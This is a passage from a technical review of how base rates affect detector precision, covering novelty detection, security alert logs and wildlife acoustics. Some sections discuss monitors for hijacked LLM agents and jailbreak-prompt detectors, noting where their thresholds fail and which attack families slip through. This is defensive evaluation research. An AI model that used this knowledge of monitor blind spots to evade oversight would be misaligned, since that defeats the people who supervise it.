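Feeney and colleagues reweighted the results from a mostly novel test set as if only a quarter of the images were novel. The same reweighting works for any base rate, so one labelled test set can show how a detector would perform when 10%, 1% or 0.1% of samples are novel.

### Several base rates from one test pool

Discarding novel samples from a balanced pool until only 2% of it is novel wastes data. The main test pool in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) had 831 positive and 825 negative samples. A 2% base rate would leave only 17 positives. A TPR of 77% measured on 17 samples has a standard error of 10 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points on all 831.

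Reweighting keeps every sample. The experimenter measures the TPR on all novel samples and the FPR on all known ones, then puts both rates and the chosen base rate π into the precision formula. The alarm-rate formula converts the same two rates into alarms per 1,000 inputs. An earlier version of the study by Abbasi and colleagues discarded positives instead, and its confidence interval for one detector at a 2% base rate was 2.46 times as wide as with reweighting.

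Averaging over many random subsamples reduces the effect of chance in any single draw. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) compared the average of 1,000 such draws with a direct formula on credit-card records, 0.17% of which were fraudulent. The two gave very similar values at every base rate tested, so the formula can replace the simulation and save computing time.

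*Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026) resampled a recording of network traffic to vary the share of attacks, and warns that this does not isolate the effect of the share. Subsampling also changes how many records remain, which ones they are and how far apart they are in the stream. These changes matter for a detector that compares each record with recent traffic.

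Reweighting assumes that an input gets the same score whatever else is in the stream, which may not hold for recent detectors that keep learning while they run. *TINS* (2026) tested one of these with 10,000 novel images and between 200 and 500,000 known ones. Its FPR95 was 2.25% with 50 novel images for each known one, and 12.22% with 50 known images for each novel one. A fixed detector's FPR95 would not depend on the ratio, whichever class counts as positive. The only safe way to test a detector that adapts is on a stream with the proportions of novel and known samples expected in use.

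### Two image detectors with the same accuracy

*Fusion Under Component Failure* compared a single detector with an ensemble at a 1% base rate. The two had the same accuracy on the paper's balanced test set of 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic faces, with synthetic faces as the positive case.

| | Single detector | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the balanced set | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| AUC | 0.996 | 0.990 |
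| TPR | 90.1% | 96.0% |
| FPR | 0.7% | 6.6% |
| Precision, 50% synthetic | 99.2% | 93.6% |
| Precision, 10% synthetic | 93.5% | 61.8% |
| Precision, 1% synthetic | 56.5% | 12.8% |
| Precision, 0.1% synthetic | 11.4% | 1.4% |

The gap in precision is slight on the balanced set and grows to a factor of eight at a base rate of 0.1%.

The single detector's 56.5% precision at a 1% base rate is uncertain because it rests on only seven false alarms among 1,000 real faces, an FPR of 0.7%. With 95% confidence, the true FPR is between about 0.3% and 1.4%, which puts the precision between 39% and 76%. Reweighting cannot narrow this range, because it uses all the known samples but adds none. The ranking of the two detectors is still reliable, since the other one raised 66 false alarms.

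A bigger concern is that the real and synthetic faces had been compressed with different JPEG settings, so a program could tell them apart from the file header alone. On a second set of 80 screenshots, the confidence interval for every detector's AUC included 0.5. The results in the table may therefore apply to little beyond this collection of faces, whatever the base rate.

### Detectors of hijacked agents

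Abbasi and colleagues study software agents that run on language models and act through tools such as mail clients and payment services. A detector examines the record of a finished session and flags it if an attacker seems to have taken over the agent. The positives are hijacked sessions rather than novel classes, and most of the detectors were trained on labelled examples of both hijacked and normal sessions. Evaluating them still raises the same problem as evaluating a novelty detector, because positives are rare in use but common in the test set.

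The study begins with an audit of eleven published evaluations. In the test sets that mixed both classes, between 16% and 86% of the samples were attacks or anomalies. None of the eleven varied that share, and only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. The evaluations were found through targeted searches up to September 2026, so the audit may have missed some work.

Abbasi and colleagues set the threshold of each of their own detectors to catch 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data and never adjusted it on test data. They then reweighted the test results to a 2% base rate of hijacked sessions. The language-model monitor in the last row is a released product component with its own decision rule.

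| Detector | AUC | TPR | FPR | Precision at 2% | Alarms per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
| Words in the full record | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | at least 77.1% | 15 |
| Language-model monitor | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 233 |

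The second detector, with an AUC of 0.879, raises 12.2 false alarms for each correct one. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%. In the original pool, where half the sessions are hijacked, the same true and false positive rates give a precision of 80%.

The detector in the fourth row did nearly perfectly because it had picked up patterns from how the benchmark was made. The sessions are synthetic, and each category has its own template, so ordinary words reveal the category. When Abbasi and colleagues applied the same detector to recorded sessions from a different benchmark, its AUC was 0.520. None of the detectors trained on the first benchmark did better than chance on the second.

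### The mix of known inputs

The negatives in the main test pool were 600 ordinary harmless sessions and 225 "hard negatives", the usual term for harmless cases that are easy to mistake for positives. The detector with an AUC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of the ordinary sessions and 38.7% of the hard ones. Its overall FPR is the average of the two, weighted by their shares:

FPR = 0.727 × 11.8% + 0.273 × 38.7% = 19.1%

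which matches the measured 19.2% apart from rounding. The shares are a choice made by whoever built the test set. At a 2% base rate, the precision would be 11.7% if all negatives were ordinary, 7.6% with the mix in the pool and 3.9% if all were hard. For this detector, going from only ordinary to only hard negatives has the same effect on precision as cutting the base rate from 2% to 0.6%.

An engineer who knows π exactly can therefore still be wrong about the precision by a factor of three. The engineer can correct this with the same kind of reweighting within the known class, by measuring the FPR for each kind of known input and averaging the rates, weighted by the shares expected in use. Abbasi and colleagues ask researchers to publish the separate rates so that others can do this for their own streams.

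When the language-model monitor used a second, commercial language model, it flagged 3.8% of the harmless sessions in one benchmark and 31.3% in the other, with the same software and decision rule. At a 2% base rate, these results imply a precision of 32.0% for the first benchmark and 5.4% for the second.

### Inputs unlike any in training

Reweighting also fails if the known inputs in deployment include a kind that the test set lacks. Agents gain new tools over time, and a harmless session that uses a new tool should still pass. Abbasi and colleagues simulated new tools by masking the names of a growing share of the 103 tools at test time, so the detector treated them as unseen.

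With every name masked and the thresholds unchanged, the FPR of the detector that counts tools rose from 19.2% to 65.7%, and that of the sequence detector rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. At its new FPR, the tool-counting detector's precision at a 2% base rate could not exceed 3.0%, even if it caught every hijacked session. The AUCs fell less sharply, from 0.879 to 0.787 and from 0.936 to 0.674 respectively, so the AUC alone gave little indication of how badly the thresholds had failed.

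The masking also reversed the ranking. The behaviour-only detector doesn't use tool names, so its AUC stayed at 0.830. The detector that adds tool counts was better while most tools were familiar, about equal when half were, and worse when none were.

Masking is artificial, so Abbasi and colleagues also held out whole domains, such as banking or email, with all their tools. The FPR of the detector with tool counts was then 50.3% to 72.2%, compared with 12.1% to 32.1% when the same domains were in the training data. A session with no familiar tools gave this detector an empty tool count, which had almost never occurred in training, and the fitted weights shifted the score of every such session towards "hijacked" by the same amount.

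Two repairs had mixed success. Hiding tool names at random during training kept the sequence detector's FPR between 5.3% and 7.0% at every level of masking. Resetting the threshold on 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain, to match the old alarm rate, lowered the tool-count detector's FPR to between 21.7% and 31.2%. But after the same reset, at a 2% base rate, the sequence detector caught only 12% to 27% of hijacked sessions. The old alarm rate came from a pool where half the sessions were positive, so it is a poor target for a stream where few are.

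### One threshold for many known classes

The FPR differs among ordinary known classes, as it does between ordinary and hard sessions. Even when the quantile rule holds the overall FPR at 5%, the false alarms can concentrate in a few classes. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) measured this for seven image classifiers, grouping the known images by the class the classifier assigned. The paper's "TPR" is the share of known images accepted, so the table shows its complement, the FPR. The score is the largest logit, and the single threshold accepts 95% of known images overall.

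| Known data | Classes | Lowest FPR of any class | Highest FPR of any class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 0% | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 100 | 0% | 16.2% |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 0% | 27.1% |

The CIFAR rows are for one of the two networks tested on each dataset. Other scores were sometimes much worse. For example, with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the known data, the detector flagged 99.2% of the images in one class of traffic sign.

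As a result, a change in the mix of known classes changes the overall FPR, even if the FPR of each class stays the same. If two known classes have FPRs of 2.5% and 8.8%, the overall FPR is 3.1% when 90% of the known inputs belong to the first class and 8.2% when 90% belong to the second. The mix of animals at a camera trap would change in this way when a migrating herd arrives.

In simulations, Guarrera and colleagues drew random class proportions for the data that set the threshold and for the test data. The further apart the two sets of proportions were, the more the FPR deviated from its 5% target. The deviation was typically about one percentage point. In 10,000 photographs of which 100 are novel, one extra percentage point of FPR adds 99 false alarms, about as many as there are novel photographs.

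Their remedy is a separate threshold for each class. The classifier first assigns a class, and the detector then compares the novelty score with that class's 95% threshold. If each class has an FPR of 5%, any mixture of them does too. In the published results, every CIFAR-10 class had an FPR of 5.0% or 5.1%. With about 1,000 fresh images per class, chance alone would spread the rates by about 0.7 points, so the thresholds were probably set on the same images used to measure the FPR. The argument for the method still holds, but its FPR on new images would vary more between classes than these results suggest.

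The drawback is that the detector can miss more novel inputs. Averaged over the novel datasets, the share missed rose from 39% to 42% on one CIFAR-10 network and from 57% to 65% on ImageNet, and fell from 73% to 71% on one CIFAR-100 network. Guarrera and colleagues consider the trade-off well worth it. That is debatable for ImageNet, because the share missed rose by 8 percentage points and a user whose known classes keep stable proportions gains little.

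Separate thresholds also need enough samples of each class. With 50 images of a class and a 5% target, the quantile rule could produce a true FPR anywhere from about 0.5% to 11%. Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge that they do not solve the problem of rare known classes. Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that training data with many rare classes often leads to high false positive rates. They try to improve the features instead of the thresholds, using a graph that links similar samples.

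### The case against AUC for rare events

The base rate is also central to a long dispute over which summary number to publish. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC curves mislead readers when positives are rare. They simulated detectors on 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, then on 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives. One detector's ROC curve included a point with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 16% in both tests. At that point, the detector raised 500 correct alarms in each test, but 160 false alarms in the first and 1,600 in the second. The precision-recall plot showed this difference as a drop in precision from about 75% to 25%.

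They also re-analysed programs that search genomes for microRNA genes, which are short and rare. One of their test sets had 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates, or 0.8%.

| Program | AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| RNAmicro | 0.886 | 0.054 |
| MiRFinder | 0.772 | 0.106 |
| miPred | 0.707 | 0.024 |

The program looks good by its AUC of 0.886, but its AUPRC of 0.054 suggests that most of the predictions a biologist tested would be false. The two measures also rank different programs first. Yet of the 33 studies that Saito and Rehmsmeier found with imbalanced data and the same type of classifier, 22 used ROC and four used precision-recall plots.

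### The reply from McDermott and colleagues

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the rule that many researchers drew from such examples, that AUPRC is the better measure whenever positives are rare. Their main theorem writes the two areas in the same form. Take the score of each novel input in turn as the threshold, and average over all novel inputs:

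- AUC = 1 − average of FPR
- AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / alarm rate)

False alarms lower both AUROC and AUPRC, but AUPRC divides the FPR by the alarm rate, so the same FPR lowers AUPRC more at a high threshold, where the detector flags few inputs.

The ten photographs from the ROC example show the effect. Two novel photographs each score below a known one, 0.37 against 0.41 and 0.22 against 0.24. Suppose an engineer could correct one of these mistakes by swapping the two scores in that pair. The last column counts each known photograph 99 times, which lowers the novel share to 1%.

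| | AUC | AUPRC, 50% novel | AUPRC, 1% novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Upper mistake corrected | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Lower mistake corrected | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

AUC rises by 0.04 either way. McDermott and colleagues prove that AUC rises by the same amount whichever misordered pair of neighbouring scores is corrected, while AUPRC always rises more when the corrected pair has higher scores. They conclude that the choice between the two measures should depend on which mistakes matter to the user, not on whether the classes are balanced.

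Another theorem covers two groups with different base rates. If one group has very few positives and its scores are calibrated, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be within the other group. For a novelty detector, the groups could be two cameras, one of which records new species far more often. Tuning the detector by AUPRC would then tend to improve it for that camera.

McDermott and colleagues tested this on artificial scores for two groups, with 5% and 1% positives. When they repeatedly made the correction that most improved AUPRC, the 5% group gained much more than the 1% group. Choosing corrections by AUC instead helped both about equally. In a more realistic version, which shuffled scores at random and kept the best result, optimizing AUPRC made the detector worse for the 1% group.

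Results on real data were weaker. These experiments used many models trained on four public datasets, covering income, criminal records, law students and hospital patients, and compared groups by sex and race. Selecting models by AUPRC favoured the group with more positives where the groups' base rates differed most, but the results were mixed where the base rates were close. All the differences were smaller than the fivefold gap in the simulation.

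They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and 135 of the other 257 cited only papers that don't make the claim. *VAE-Inf* (2026) still repeats it, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) also favor AUC in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, and argue that a classifier's quality is hard to separate from the class ratio in its AUPRC.

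### Comparing models or forecasting alarms

Both sides agree on the arithmetic but address different situations. Saito and Rehmsmeier discuss only the final evaluation of a finished classifier, ideally on test data with the proportions of the real population, and ask how trustworthy its positive predictions will be. McDermott and colleagues mostly address researchers who compare models without knowing where they will be used. In that setting, McDermott and colleagues do not object to a misleadingly high AUC, because only the order of the models matters. They also accept AUPRC where false positives are expensive and no group needs protecting, as in choosing a few molecules for costly laboratory tests.

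The main disagreement is about which metric should rank models when the costs are unknown but novelty is known to be rare. McDermott and colleagues advise favouring the correction of ranking mistakes at low scores when misses are expensive, whatever the class balance. This advice is too broad, because the best threshold also depends on the base rate. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, detector A's best operating point has an FPR of 69% in a balanced stream and 3.6% at a base rate of 1%. At the 1% base rate, the far left of the ROC curve matters most, even though misses are expensive. Hand showed in his objection to the AUC that giving every ranking mistake the same weight is not neutral either.

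Neither AUC nor AUPRC is enough to forecast the alarm burden. The detector of Abbasi and colleagues has an AUC of 0.879 and, at a 2% base rate, an AUPRC of 0.232. Its precision at the chosen threshold is 0.076, so about 8% of its alarms are correct, not the quarter a reader could infer from the AUPRC. AUPRC is higher because it averages over all thresholds, including very high ones with few false alarms, where this detector does not operate. The alarm rate of 203 per 1,000 sessions would be more useful to a security team.

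### AUPRC at a fixed reference base rate

AUPRC values from test sets with different shares of novel samples cannot be compared, because a detector that scores at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to that share. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, list the shares in common anomaly benchmarks, which range from 0.19% for a collection of time series to 90% for CIFAR-10 with one class as normal. Random scores therefore get an AUPRC of about 0.002 on the time series and 0.90 on CIFAR-10. The share can also differ within one dataset. In the MVTec set of industrial photographs, 73% of the test images show a defect but only 3.3% of the pixels are defective, so AUPRC for finding defective images cannot be compared with AUPRC for finding defective pixels.

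Dividing AUPRC by the share of attacks does not remove its dependence on that share. In *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks*, the main detector's AUPRC on the network recording was 0.367 with 5% attacks and 0.545 with 25%. These values are 7.4 and 2.2 times the share of attacks, so the detector looks better at 25% by AUPRC but better at 5% by the ratio.

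Siblini and colleagues instead compute every precision as if the test set had a reference base rate π₀:

calibrated precision = TP / (TP + FP × [π(1 − π₀)] / [π₀(1 − π)])

where π is the share in the test set. The factor on FP cancels the ratio of known to novel samples in the test and puts the reference ratio in its place, so the result is the ordinary precision formula evaluated at π₀. Averaging it over the scores of the novel inputs gives the calibrated average precision, which is the AUPRC the test would have produced at π₀. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) applies the same correction to F1.

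Siblini and colleagues tested calibrated versions of AUPRC and F1 by generating a million points from two overlapping bell curves and lowering the share of positives from 50% to 0.1%. The ordinary AUPRC and F1 changed greatly, even though the score distribution for each class stayed the same, while the calibrated versions barely changed. When they made the curves overlap more and varied the share of positives at random, the calibrated measures fell smoothly and the ordinary ones fluctuated.

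The choice of π₀ matters. Detectors A and B, which have the same AUC, are nearly level at one reference rate and far apart at another:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Average precision at π₀ = 50% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Average precision at π₀ = 1% | 0.27 | 0.64 |

Siblini and colleagues found the same pattern in real models when they ranked 30 models on each of 614 public datasets by several measures. The measures mostly agreed where the classes were fairly balanced, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.81 between any two. On the four datasets with fewer than 1% positives, many measures disagreed about the best model, and average precision calibrated to 50% ranked the models more like AUC than like ordinary AUPRC. They therefore recommend setting π₀ close to the real base rate or, for a system about to go into use, to the lowest base rate its owner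 expects, which gives a worst case.

Calibrating to π₀ corrects only for the share of novel samples. Two test sets with different hard negatives still give different values at the same π₀, and a measure tied to one threshold can still favour a model for the wrong reason. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports an example from its results on diabetes data, where the test population had more positives than the training population. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the new method's F1 was 0.089 higher than the baseline's, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The whole gain disappeared when the baseline's threshold was instead chosen on the training population.

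## False alarms on real data streams

Reweighting predicts a detector's precision at a base rate different from its test set's. These predictions are hard to check because someone has to know which alarms in the stream were real. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) knew this for a detector they ran on three pools of dates.

### One detector, three base rates

The detector looks for economic announcements in the price of an S&P 500 futures contract. It reports an announcement if the price moves far enough within two minutes of a candidate time. The candidate times fell on the Federal Reserve's meeting dates, the first Friday of each month (when the US jobs report usually comes out), and business days 6 to 16 of each month (when inflation figures come out).

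| Pool of dates | Candidates | Base rate | Detections | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve calendar | 140 | 100% | 126 | 0 | 100% |
| First Fridays | 200 | 82% | 122 | 11 | 91.0% |
| Business days 6–16 | 1,569 | 10.5% | 596 | 487 | 18.3% |

Measured precision on the inflation dates was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% given by the Bayes formula. Averaging the top two values, which assumes that precision is a fixed property of the detector, gives 95.5%.

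Every Federal Reserve date had a real announcement, so false alarms were impossible and the problem could not show up there. The first Fridays included 36 dates without an announcement, and the detector flagged 11 of them. Its FPR on the first Fridays was therefore 31%, even though its precision was 91%.

The high FPR came from a mistake in the detector. Its rule required a price move of ten standard deviations, but it measured the standard deviation over one second and the move over two minutes. Random price changes spread about 11 times as far over two minutes as over one second, so the threshold was actually less than one standard deviation of a two-minute move. Purely random prices exceed that threshold 36.1% of the time. Huang and colleagues found the mistake in their own pipeline when they calculated that figure.

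The 17.7% confirms the formula but is not quite a forecast, because Huang and colleagues took the TPR and the base rate from the inflation dates themselves. The first Fridays alone would still have allowed a decent forecast. Their TPR of 68% and FPR of 31% give a precision of 21% at a base rate of 10.5%.

Huang and colleagues could check every detection because government agencies and the Federal Reserve publish their release dates independently of share prices. Someone who builds a dataset with a detector usually has only the detections. The false ones are hard to pick out because the detector selected them for the same large price moves as the real ones.

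The detector in this study looks for a known kind of event with a fixed rule, so the study tests the arithmetic of base rates but not novelty scoring. Its FPR was also similar in two of the pools, at 31% on first Fridays and 35% on the inflation dates, probably because random price moves look much the same on any day. Known inputs to a novelty detector can differ far more between the calibration set and the stream.

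### Thresholds moved from curated prompts to real users

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a difference on detectors of jailbreak prompts, which try to make a language model break its safety rules. Four of the five detectors read the language model's internal signals. One of these, MTK, works much like a novelty detector, because it flags prompts whose signals deviate from those of harmless prompts.

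They set each threshold by the quantile rule to target an FPR of 5%, using 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the FPR on 500 harmless ToxicChat prompts, which real users had written. MTK's FPR was 11.6%, 23.6%, 25.2% and 27.2% on the four language models tested.

With 200 calibration prompts, the FPR can miss its target by chance, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone would rarely push it above about 9%. The size of the calibration set did not explain the gap either, because MTK had a lower FPR when they calibrated it on the same number of ToxicChat prompts instead of Dolly prompts. On WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts, the thresholds set on Dolly gave an FPR above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model.

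Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, which reduced the threshold. Dolly was one of the sources of MTK's reference data, so its prompts may have looked more familiar than others.

Recalibrating on ToxicChat brought MTK's FPR back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the detectors then detected fewer attacks. The table shows the change for the linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the language model's internal activations. The detection rate is the average over twelve attack families.

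| Language model | FPR, Dolly threshold | FPR, ToxicChat threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 4.0% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 3.0% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 2.8% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | about 5% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Recalibration moved the detector's threshold but did not change its ROC curve. The high detection rates in the fourth column had depended on 2.5 to 4 times as many false alarms as planned.

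The averages also hide large differences between families. On Llama-2, MTK had a high AUC of 0.942 on one family but caught only 11.4% of its samples at an FPR of 5.4%. At an FPR of 7.6%, it caught all of them. The family's scores lie so close together that a small error in the threshold can make the detector miss most of the family.

### From error rates to workload

The number of alarms a detector raises in a day is

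alarms per day = volume × (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, and one in a thousand is an attack. The table below shows the workload the linear probe on Llama-2 would create if each reviewer spent one minute on each alarm and worked eight hours a day. The bottom row uses the probe's measured rates at a stricter target FPR of 1%.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Attacks caught | False alarms | Reviewers needed |
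|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, 5% target | 95.4% | 19.8% | 954 | 197,802 | 414 |
| ToxicChat, 5% target | 70.5% | 4.0% | 705 | 39,960 | 85 |
| ToxicChat, 1% target | 36.3% | 1.2% | 363 | 11,988 | 26 |

If the service blocked flagged prompts automatically, it would need no reviewers, but the same number of harmless requests would go unanswered.

When novelty is rare, nearly all alarms are false, so the number of alarms to review is roughly the volume times the FPR. An engineer can therefore work out the highest acceptable FPR from the number of reviewers available. Nine reviewers could check 4,320 alarms a day, so the FPR must be below about 0.4%. Showing that a detector meets this limit takes about 750 harmless prompts without a false alarm, more than the 500 in the ToxicChat test.

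### The alarm log of a security centre

Few organisations publish counts of their alarms. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues obtained the logs of a US supercomputing centre with a nine-person security team. The centre's network monitoring software raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day from 2018 to 2022. The software uses hand-written rules rather than a novelty score, but the team also has to find a few real cases among many alarms.

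With the help of the team's analysts, the researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Harmless activity that matched a rule | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

The share of false alarms depends on what counts as a correct alarm. Precision is about 0.01% if only successful attacks count, and at least 27% if failed attempts count too. The harmless activity included the organisation's own security scans, which look like attacks. The same ambiguity arises when a camera trap's detector flags an unusual infrared picture of a buffalo, which a ranger looking for new species will count as a false alarm.

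Software blocked the source of about 45% of the alerts, leaving 13,764 a day. If all nine team members worked every day and did nothing else, each would have 19 seconds per alert.

The 1,114 alerts from successful attacks came from three attacks, which raised 1,101, 12 and 1 alerts. The third attack's only alert came on a day with 24,921 alerts in total. Without the first attack, 13 of the 14.4 million alerts came from a real break-in, or about one in a million. Precision per alert is therefore a poor guide to the chance of noticing any particular attack. Four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 were discovered by users, administrators or other tools rather than by the monitoring software.

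### How people respond when most alarms are false

Axelsson had no measurements of how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often report events that did not happen, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming, and four did not.

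Alahmadi and colleagues describe checking alarms as tedious work that can lead to burnout and eventually desensitisation. Their example is the 2013 theft of credit card data from the US retailer Target. A new detection tool had found the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target's staff had also switched off a function that could have deleted the malware automatically. According to the study, most security centres avoid automatic responses because they distrust the alarms and fear disrupting the business.

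An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues, however, found that security staff did not regard false positives as a serious problem. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest this is because practitioners attribute most of these alarms to harmless activity that correctly matched a rule, and do not think of such alarms as mistakes by the tool.

These are practitioners' reports about their own work, from centres that the researchers reached through senior contacts. They make it plausible that people stop paying attention, but they don't show how quickly this happens as precision falls. Axelsson's most influential assumption therefore still lacks a measured value.

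In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 full-time analysts at a European security centre six real cases from the centre's own systems and asked whether each was a true or a false alarm. The analysts were right 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations matched the actual cause.

When few alarms are true, an analyst with 83% accuracy can still confirm mostly false ones. Suppose an analyst is right about 83% of true alarms and 83% of false ones, and 1% of the alarms are true. Only 4.7% of the alarms the analyst confirms are real. Analysts may also be less accurate in practice than in the experiment, where they had six cases to consider instead of thousands a day.

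### Rare animals in field recordings

In wildlife monitoring, one threshold can suit common species and fail for rare ones. *A bird species occurrence dataset from passive audio recordings* describes a survey of Gothenburg, Sweden, in which software identified birds by their sounds and gave each detection a confidence score. At a threshold of 0.85, the software reported 206 species. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 added 15 more, with one or two detections each. An ornithologist listened to the recordings and found that all of these added detections were false.

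The ornithologist then checked up to 50 recordings for each of nine other species that could plausibly live in the area but had scored below 0.85. All 442 recordings were false detections. With samples this small, up to about 6% of the detections of any one species could still be real, but that is too few to be useful.

Base rates differ between species, and every detection of an absent species is a false alarm. *Automated detection of gibbon calls from passive acoustic monitoring data* (2024) reports on software used to detect gibbon calls in forests where gibbons live. At a fixed threshold, 285 of 3,046 detections in Malaysia and 203 of 1,919 in Cambodia were false, so precision was about 90% at both sites. The base rate of a new species is much closer to that in the Gothenburg case than to that of the gibbons.

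The workload from false alarms can also change while the error rate stays the same. *Two-Stage Wildlife Event Classification for Edge Deployment* describes a puma alarm that has run at two sites since May 2025. It raised 98 false alarms in 12,436 camera triggers, or 0.8%. There are about 100 triggers on a calm night and can be about 1,000 on a night with wind, rain or snow. At the same error rate, a calm night would have about one false alarm and a stormy night about eight. If a puma came once a week and the system always caught it, even a calm week would have five or six false alarms for each real one.

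### Resetting the threshold from checked detections

Recalibrating on recent traffic restored the intended FPR for the jailbreak detectors, but it did not fix their precision, which also depends on the base rate. *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026) describes a way to aim at precision directly, as part of a survey method for African savanna. Experts listen to a sample of detections across all confidence levels, and the software fits a curve for the probability that a detection with confidence c is correct:

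P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ × logit(c))))

where logit(c) is the natural logarithm of c / (1 − c). The new threshold is the confidence at which this probability reaches 90%. A species gets its own curve if it has at least eight checked clips that include both correct and false detections.

For example, suppose the fit gives β₀ = −1 and β₁ = 2. Only 27% of detections right at the survey's default threshold of 0.50 would be correct. Raising the threshold to 0.83 would bring that figure to 90%. Overall precision would be higher than 90%, because detections above the threshold are more reliable than those right at it.

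The fitted curve reflects the base rate in the recordings that the experts checked. If the species were ten times rarer elsewhere, Bayes' rule would lower β₀ by ln(10), or about 2.3, and the threshold would rise to 0.94. The curve therefore has to be fitted to data from the stream in which the detector will run. A class that nobody has seen yet is harder to handle, because it has no correct detections to fit.

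### Checking flagged items a second time

The most common remedy for false alarms in these field studies is to check flagged items again. *Estimating the abundance of the critically endangered Baltic Proper harbour porpoise* describes a search for a population so small that many underwater recorders may never have picked up a real animal. The researchers developed a stricter classifier to reduce false detections. Experts then inspected the recordings from places with the equivalent of less than an hour of detected porpoise clicks a year, because these were the most likely to contain no porpoises. They reviewed 40,726 days of recordings, equal to about 112 years from a single device.

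That method puts human effort where the base rate, and therefore precision, is lowest. It works because each recorder stays in one place, so its number of detections indicates how common the animal is there.

*Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys* describes two ways to handle false detections. For two bird species whose classifiers made too many, experienced listeners reviewed the clips with the highest scores. For a third, the whip-poor-will, the researchers instead used a strict threshold, which gave no false positives on a test set but found only 35% of the calls.

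Missing 65% of the calls matters less if the bird calls often. The recorders covered 16 days at each site. If a bird made five detectable calls in that time and the classifier had an independent 65% chance of missing each one, the chance of catching at least one would be 88%. A strict threshold therefore works well for a new species that settles near a camera but poorly for an animal that passes once.

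### Waiting for repeated signals

Acting only on repeated alarms uses the same idea. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, and one user in a thousand is an intruder. After one alarm, the chance that the user is an intruder is 7%. After two independent alarms it is 86%, but requiring both alarms raises the share of missed intruders from 20% to 36%.

Tematelewo describes this trade-off in a network of weather stations across Africa, where dust and debris can block a rain gauge. A blocked gauge reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading. The network's fault detector produced too many false positives, and each one could send a technician to a working station. Pooling several days of readings reduces false alarms but leaves a blocked gauge undetected for longer.

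*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long to wait before acting on an alarm when intruders are rare. In simulations, a simplified version of the best waiting rule did better than acting after a fixed number of alarms or using Bayes' formula to decide at once. The result comes from a model of intruders, not a working system.

The independence assumption fails when a harmless cause persists and triggers the alarm repeatedly. In the logs of the supercomputing centre, the most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system. A rule that requires repeated alarms would have ranked it above every real attacker.

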